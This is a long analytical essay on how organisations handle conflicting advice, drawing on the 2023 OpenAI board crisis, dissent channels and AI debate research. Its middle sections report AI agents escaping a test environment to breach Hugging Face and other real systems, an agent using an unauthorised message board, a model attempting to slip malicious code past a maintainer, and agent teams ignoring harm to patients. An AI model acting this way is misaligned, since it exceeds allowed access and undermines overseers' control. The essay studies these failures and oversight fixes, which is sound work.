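On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors who controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The board's public announcement accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples.

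Sutskever described the preparations in October 2025, in a deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had discussed Altman's conduct with the three outside directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo alleging that Altman repeatedly lied, undermined his executives and set them against each other. He sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would end the discussions.

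Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One allegation was that Altman had misled her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon and did not know whether the model in question had gone through the review. Another allegation, about Altman's previous job, had passed from a colleague to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. Sutskever believed what Murati told him, and it did not occur to him to check with the others. The memo suggested people to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had followed up.

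The directors also had evidence of their own. Toner later said that they had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The memo may have confirmed what they already suspected. But it was a single, secret source of information. There is no public record of anyone arguing Altman's side before the vote, and Altman did not know that he needed to defend himself.

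The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Altman ran the company and could affect the witnesses' careers, and warning him early might have silenced them. Alexander George's system, by contrast, relies on a leader who wants to hear both sides. The directors could still have had a lawyer question Kwon and the other witnesses in confidence, then let Altman respond just before the vote. Sutskever himself thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

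The directors heard the case against firing Altman after they had fired him. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, signed it too. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger, but the talks went no further.

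Altman's supporters mostly argued about the consequences of removing him, not the accuracy of the memo. Many had a financial interest, since employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But they also told the directors that most of the staff might leave, which the directors had needed to know before voting. On 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back under a new board, on which only D'Angelo kept his seat.

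The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal had come from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published no fuller account, and Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the lawyers produced no written report. Later directors therefore cannot easily check which of the memo's allegations the lawyers tested.

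Musk's case came to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty in testimony that May. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati testified by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Murati was the memo's main source, and she had now given her account under oath. But the trial was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, so the lawyers did not need to settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

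### What OpenAI's leaders knew about the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, left the test environment. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Together they give this sequence of warnings and responses:

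| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had compromised a shared software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
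| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had breached its systems | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to connect their own agents to the breach | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group holds a different part of the answer. As an invented example, suppose that an alert like the one on 27 June has a 2 per cent chance of involving an agent that can leave its test environment, and that the May observation and the details of the June alert are independent evidence, each of which multiplies the odds by ten. Somebody who knew only one of them would put the chance at about 17 per cent, and somebody who knew both would put it at about 67 per cent. Two teams could therefore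 each reasonably let a test continue when a person with both reports would have stopped it.

OpenAI's reviewers also knew the outcome. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The advice of 27 June looks worse to a reader who knows about Hugging Face than it may have looked to staff who receive many alerts. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse because responders had found a serious compromise by then. OpenAI has not published who argued for restarting, whether anyone objected, or what executives were told about it.

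At least one warning may have reached OpenAI's leadership. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September, according to which two employees had emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Marcus is a persistent critic of the company, but the Times reporters had seen the messages.

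The emails are consistent with OpenAI's account, since they concerned monitoring in general and the May observation concerned particular agents. They point to a different fault, though. Better reporting would help if a warning never reached the right leaders, but if executives received one and put the release date first, they also needed someone who could require them to respond to it. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

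OpenAI's new rules deal mostly with reporting and decision-making authority. The company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed persuasive evidence to stop the test. False alarms will interrupt more work, but pausing a test is usually a minor disruption and easy to undo. OpenAI's published plan does not give anyone the job of arguing against a restart.

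### Who decided to tell outsiders

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. The public record does not show who made that decision or whether anyone advised waiting. On 24 July the company said outside advisors were helping with its review and the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear when the committee first heard of the warnings from May and June.

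OpenAI may have found it impractical to stay silent because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had collected technical evidence that included OpenAI's name. In an earlier case, OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit formal models of hidden evidence, in which an advisor discloses more readily when someone else is likely to reveal the truth.

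By September, outsiders doubted that OpenAI had told them everything. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman that new evidence pointed to a wider campaign by the agents than OpenAI had disclosed. He also cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. By then, OpenAI had worked with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which had published their own report on the models' behaviour. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

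Anthropic found its incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It searched 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified its testing partner and the organisations, except one it had not yet managed to reach. It published its findings on 30 July.

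None of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have stayed silent for longer. Its decision to disclose them counts in its favour, though its leaders may have feared that a later discovery would look worse after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic does not say who made the decision or what the alternatives were. Until April's intrusions came to light in July, nobody had given its executives a reason to look for them, so a rival advisor inside the company would have had nothing to report unless the advisor had searched the records.

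Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well they pursue the aims their developers intend). It noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which also supports this reading, but an older model carried on after recognising that it had reached a real system. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. It was discussing an outside review with METR, which would test an interpretation that is also the more comfortable one for the company.

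### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act. Its AI Office examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and judged it insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It then sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, partly because it exempts some research, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

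Neither the replies nor the companies' internal discussions are public, so outsiders cannot tell how the questions changed the advice executives received. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information, which gives executives a reason to check what their staff tell them before repeating it and gives lawyers more influence over what people write down. OpenAI's technical report mentions that outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were hired to assist its lawyers. Companies often do this because it can keep findings confidential in later lawsuits. Executives may then hear a franker account than regulators do, or they may also hear less because staff stop putting their doubts in writing.

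### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

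OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished dissent, enforced an ordinary rule, or applied a rule more strictly to people who had become inconvenient.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever explanation is right. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They argued that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, nobody would know what was acceptable. They have an obvious interest in this account, but their point about unclear rules holds even if OpenAI's accusations are true. An employee deciding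 whether to send a worrying result to an outside evaluator needs to know beforehand whether that is allowed.

### Dissent channels in two government agencies

A dissent channel is a formal route that lets employees send a disagreement past their own managers to senior leaders. The American State Department created one in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. Employees can send messages about policy to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house analysts, and supervisors may not block them. The staff shares each message with the secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days, consults the offices responsible for the policy, and normally sends a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department does not have to change the policy. The rules forbid reprisals and protect the dissenter's identity.

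One of the first dissents showed the limits of that protection. In April 1971, American officials in Dacca, now the capital of Bangladesh, protested against their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed their telegram. Richard Nixon was using Pakistan's president as a secret go-between with China, and Blood soon lost his post. In 2017, about a thousand State Department employees signed a dissent against Donald Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. The president's spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go."

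The State Department's dissent channel can still deliver a warning quickly. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that Afghan forces might soon collapse and urging a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read it. The department had already begun planning flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans. Kabul fell a month later. When a congressional committee demanded the cable, Blinken resisted for weeks, arguing that diplomats would stop writing candidly if they expected Congress to read their dissents.

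The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, does more to resolve a disagreement. Under its procedure for differing professional opinions:

1. An employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written opinion.
3. A senior manager appoints a small panel, which usually includes someone from a list the employee proposes.
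4. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. The manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff.

The commission also has a quicker procedure, called non-concurrence, for employees who refuse to approve a draft decision. They write down their reasons, and their managers must answer in writing before the responsible official signs. That official sees the objection while it can still change the decision.

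Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in July 2013. He argued that earthquakes on newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The commission rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September. He got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, which a State Department dissenter does not necessarily get. But the plant kept running during the dispute, and the public learned of it from a news agency before the commission released the documents.

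Both agencies ban retaliation, but the bans are hard to enforce because managers can give a dissenter a dull assignment or a weaker appraisal without mentioning the dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own reviews found that some employees believed using its procedures had hurt their careers. Such beliefs can deter others from dissenting as effectively as actual retaliation, even though they don't prove that it occurred.

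### Copying the channels in AI projects

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a possible government project to build AI that matches humans at all mental work. The channel would have to resolve disputes as well as report them, which makes it closer to the nuclear model. A surrogate would argue the case for dissenting technical staff, who could stay anonymous. Information about dangerous abilities would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. Hastings-Woodhouse would also extend legal protection to whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

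Anonymity would be difficult. If four people ran a test, their managers can guess who objected to it. A surrogate would help more if the project let them see the test records, so that their argument did not depend on details only one employee could have known.

Private companies have adopted parts of the idea. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to let staff who handle severe risks report them anonymously. Developers must update the reporting employee every month and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. Neither the State Department's rules nor California's would have been fast enough for OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The State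 Department's normal deadline for a full reply to a dissent sent on 26 May would have fallen between 9 July and 20 August.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI company would need something similar for the first hours, along with staff who can pause a test. A slower panel could then decide whether to restart the test, and the person who objected would help choose one of its members.

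People can use a dissent channel only if they know they disagree with a decision. The team that saw the warning signs in May may not have known that anyone was deciding whether to continue the tests, and the staff who gave the advice in June may not have known there was anything to dispute. A rule that reports of unauthorised internet access automatically go to everyone responsible for the tests would have helped them more than a right to object.

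## Exercises and experiments on AI questions

Governments and companies can rehearse an AI crisis, and they can use AI models as rival advisors. Rehearsals give some idea of what people do with conflicting advice about AI, but their organisers have not compared different ways of arranging that advice. Researchers who test AI advisors do compare them, but mostly on factual questions with known answers.

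### Rehearsing an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers in a staged crisis and talk through what they would do. RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of these exercises on advanced AI. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people play the department heads who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared. Halfway through, the facilitator announces a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse.

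*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who launched it, and the players gave incompatible advice depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks.

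The players could not work out who was responsible by debating it, so some looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever had launched the attack, such as protecting power and water systems and isolating data centres the attackers might have reached. A leader whose advisors disagree about an unknown fact can ask them for such steps while someone investigates.

Other disagreements were about priorities. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then says it has already built such a system and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's.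 Players who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Both groups also had to decide whether to believe the company.

European officials had the same trouble checking a developer's claims. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals using an AI model. Their fictional government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They also lost time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because nobody had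 agreed beforehand what would count as one.

The exercise with the most players was about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten sessions in which 119 people played through a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had merely strengthened existing threats or changed them altogether, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them.

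In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that AI company executives were making similar plans for the aftermath of an AI disaster.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that dates from 2018. It typically has four teams, which play governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. A game takes four to five hours, and its creators have not found a satisfactory way to shorten it. Because the teams compete with each other, players learn more about races between decision-makers than about advisors who compete for one leader's attention.

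None of these exercises varied the advisory structure. In the Robot Insurgency sessions, every group had a facilitator acting as broker and a set of options written by staff, so we can't tell whether two opposed advocates would have led to different recommendations. Like the participants in the laboratory experiments, the players had no budget or career at stake. Of the 50 players in those four sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only 17 were current or former officials.

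*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, in which national security experts made recommendations to a fictional president. The researchers randomly varied what each team heard about a new AI-enabled weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Organisers could test rival advisors in a similar way by giving some groups a single staff recommendation and others two opposed advocates, then recording whether each group asked for a crucial piece of evidence.

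Such experiments would need many sessions. Suppose RAND had split its 52 sessions evenly between the two arrangements. If opposed advocates raised the share of groups that asked for the evidence from 30 to 70 per cent, the experiment would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance would have been less than one in three.

### How AI debate should work

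In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems would argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and developers would train them to win the judge's verdict. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, this training should favour honest arguments.

Checking a sum is a simple case where this works. Two advisors give different totals for the number of chips in 1,024 shipments, and the judge has time to check only one shipment. Each advisor gives separate totals for the first 512 shipments and the remaining 512. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single shipment, which the judge can check. If there were only one advisor and that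 advisor gave a false total, the judge would have no opponent's figures to help find the false entry.

This works because the question divides into parts and the judge can check the last one. But a dishonest system may divide a false claim into so many steps that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the faulty one. Researchers have designed newer forms of debate to deal with this problem.

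*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early experiments on debate. Debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2023, human judges did better with two opposed debaters than with one advisor, and in 2024 another team found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models. But when the debaters had no hidden text, another 2024 study found that judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

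### Results with human and AI judges

Two recent studies tested debate on people, some of whom began with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues used 100 claims about scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

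Both studies compared debate with advice from a single AI. In such tests the single advisor normally argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Judges' scores before the advice indicate how well they did with no advisor.

| Judges | Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, claims about COVID-19 | Two opposed advisors | 63% | 70% |
| People, claims about COVID-19 | One advisor | 61% | 60% |
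| People, little-known science | Two opposed advisors | 41% | 58% |
| People, little-known science | One advisor | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known science | Two opposed advisors | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known science | One advisor | 84% | 77% |

The COVID-19 study is the stronger evidence for debate, because judges in the two groups began at about the same level and finished ten points apart. The single advisor did the most harm to people with mainstream views. It talked some of them out of correct beliefs, and the group's accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent.

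The gain in the 2026 study is larger but less certain. Its percentages come from 92 judges who heard debates and 80 who heard one advisor. A simple comparison of the two groups' final scores gives a p-value of about 0.25, which is weak evidence that debate left people better informed than a single advisor. The debate group also began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

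The judges were more accurate when the researchers combined their verdicts. The accuracy of their majority vote rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy. Averaging intelligence analysts' separate estimates, without discussion, had also reduced their errors.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after hearing debates, while a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72 to about 48. This matters to companies that want a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Other researchers have begun to train models through debate. One team found that this made models less likely to exploit flaws in how developers score them, but another found that the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

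### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can object as often as its users want and, unlike a human devil's advocate, has no career or friendships to protect. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Chiang and colleagues added a language model as devil's advocate to groups that were predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under some conditions they made better decisions.

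Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti, a task with no correct answer. After a first draft, one group reviewed its own work. Another followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. The rest received eight objections from an AI agent, each from the viewpoint of someone with an interest in the site. The agent's instructions closely matched the written steps, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the agent.

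Students who followed the written steps and students who faced the agent both reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than students who only reviewed their own work. Those who faced the agent also produced more new ideas, and discarded more, than those who followed the steps. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a method. Some psychologists suspect the same of human devil's advocates. The researchers counted ideas and edits and asked students how much they had reconsidered, but they did not establish that the final designs would serve the city better.

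Neither experiment compared the AI critic with a person who sincerely disagreed. A model told to object is an assigned dissenter, and assigned dissenters did worse than sincere ones in the experiments on dissent in groups. An AI critic would probably be most useful before a meeting, when an official can find weak points in a paper without defending it in front of colleagues.

### Mutual criticism in teams of AI agents

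AI agents increasingly work in teams and can check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team makes the same safety choices as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

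The researchers required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases. Meeting the 95 per cent goal meant catching 27 cases, which would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

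Teams of one manager and eight programmers missed more patients to stay within the budget than single agents did. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. It was 35 or 36 points lower with two other models, and 1 and 5 points lower with the two least capable.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change anyone's code. Across the five models, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The safety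 lead alone added about 26 points and the written requirements alone about 15.

Transcripts of the agents' work suggest that teams caught fewer cases because their agents less often tested the finished program, and so less often noticed that it was missing patients. Agents in teams that did notice were also more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On average, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Similarly, in July 2026, several people at OpenAI had each seen part of a warning about its agents, but nobody acted on the whole warning.

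The result was similar but less clear in a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. Its goals of attracting readers and avoiding misinformation conflicted. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead produced proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's. Another Claude model scored the proposals, so it may have missed the same problems as the writers.

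The experiments did not test rival advisors, because all the agents in a team ran on the same model and none had a reason to want a different outcome from the others. They are evidence against relying on criticism among similar colleagues. The safety lead could change the code, while a human advisor can usually only recommend a change, so a company that appoints a head of safety without the power to alter or delay a product should not expect the same improvement. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

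### Advisors that share errors

Two AI advisors may not give a leader two independent opinions. In the Carro experiments, both debaters were copies of one model, but the researchers knew the right answer and assigned one copy to defend it. Nobody can make that assignment in a real decision, so the two copies might argue for two bad options. If the model lacks an important fact, neither copy will mention it.

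The same researchers found direct evidence that similar models reinforce each other's mistakes. They formed panels of AI judges, instructed some to hold a true general belief and others a false one, showed them a debate, and let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 17 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the correct answer only 9 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the figures were 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised overall accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

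The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the mixture of models alone. Still, a minister who wants two AI advisors has good reason to choose models from different companies. Even those may share errors, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Advisors that persuade better than they inform

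A persuasive advisor can leave a leader worse informed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges who heard only one AI advisor agreed more often with stronger advisors, and became less accurate as a result. For example, a judge might be right 60 per cent of the time alone and have an advisor that is right half the time. If the judge adopts the advisor's answer in 30 per cent of cases, the judge's accuracy falls to 57 per cent. If the advisor is more persuasive and the judge adopts its answer in 80 per cent of cases, accuracy falls to 52 per cent.

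The loss depends on how often the advisor is right. If the same advisor were right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy would rise to 69 per cent in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. The experiments therefore describe what happens when a leader cannot tell whether a persuasive advisor is being honest, and don't imply that AI advice usually misleads people.

In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) cite evidence that AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts who have an incentive to persuade. They worry especially about decisions on how to control AI, such as a chief executive's choice to relax safety standards. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but people spotted the attempt and stopped it. Levy and colleagues asked eight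 researchers to rank five ways that AI persuasion might weaken human control, and the researchers disagreed widely. Some thought practical obstacles would defeat most attempts. A poor argument can also backfire by making its target suspicious.

An opposing AI advisor, like the human advocates in George's system, protects the leader only if it is as skilled as the advisor it opposes. In the 2024 experiments with hidden texts, making both debaters more persuasive helped the judges, because each could expose the other's weak points. Opposition would also fail if both advisors wanted the same thing. Two copies of a model that secretly favoured looser controls on AI would resemble the advisors with similar biases in the formal models, where a second opinion can be useless.

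### Questions without a checkable answer

Debates about COVID-19 and little-known science, and the risk predictions in Chiang's experiment, all involved questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. Levy and colleagues call such questions objective and distinguish them from attitudinal questions, such as whether a field of research is promising. Most policy decisions mix the two. Whether a company's chips reached China is an objective question, even if investigators struggle to answer it. Whether slowing Chinese laboratories is worth a trade war depends on how much a president cares about each.

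The sepsis task contains the same mixture. The researchers could count the cases a program caught, but they couldn't work out from that count how much to spend to catch one more. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team, so a higher safety score shows closer agreement with that choice, not necessarily a better decision. RAND's exercises have no standard, and their organisers mainly collected the questions that players wanted answered.

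A leader can still use opposed advisors, human or AI, on the objective parts of a policy question. In the Two Moonshots exercise, a pair with access to the system's test results could have argued about whether it did what the company claimed. The players would still have disagreed about whether falling behind China was worse than losing control of AI. But the two disagreements are not fully separate, because people's attitudes affect which factual claims they believe. An official who already fears China may accept a company's claim to have overtaken China on weaker evidence than a colleague would. The broker could therefore ask for judgments on the company's claim before anyone recommends a policy.
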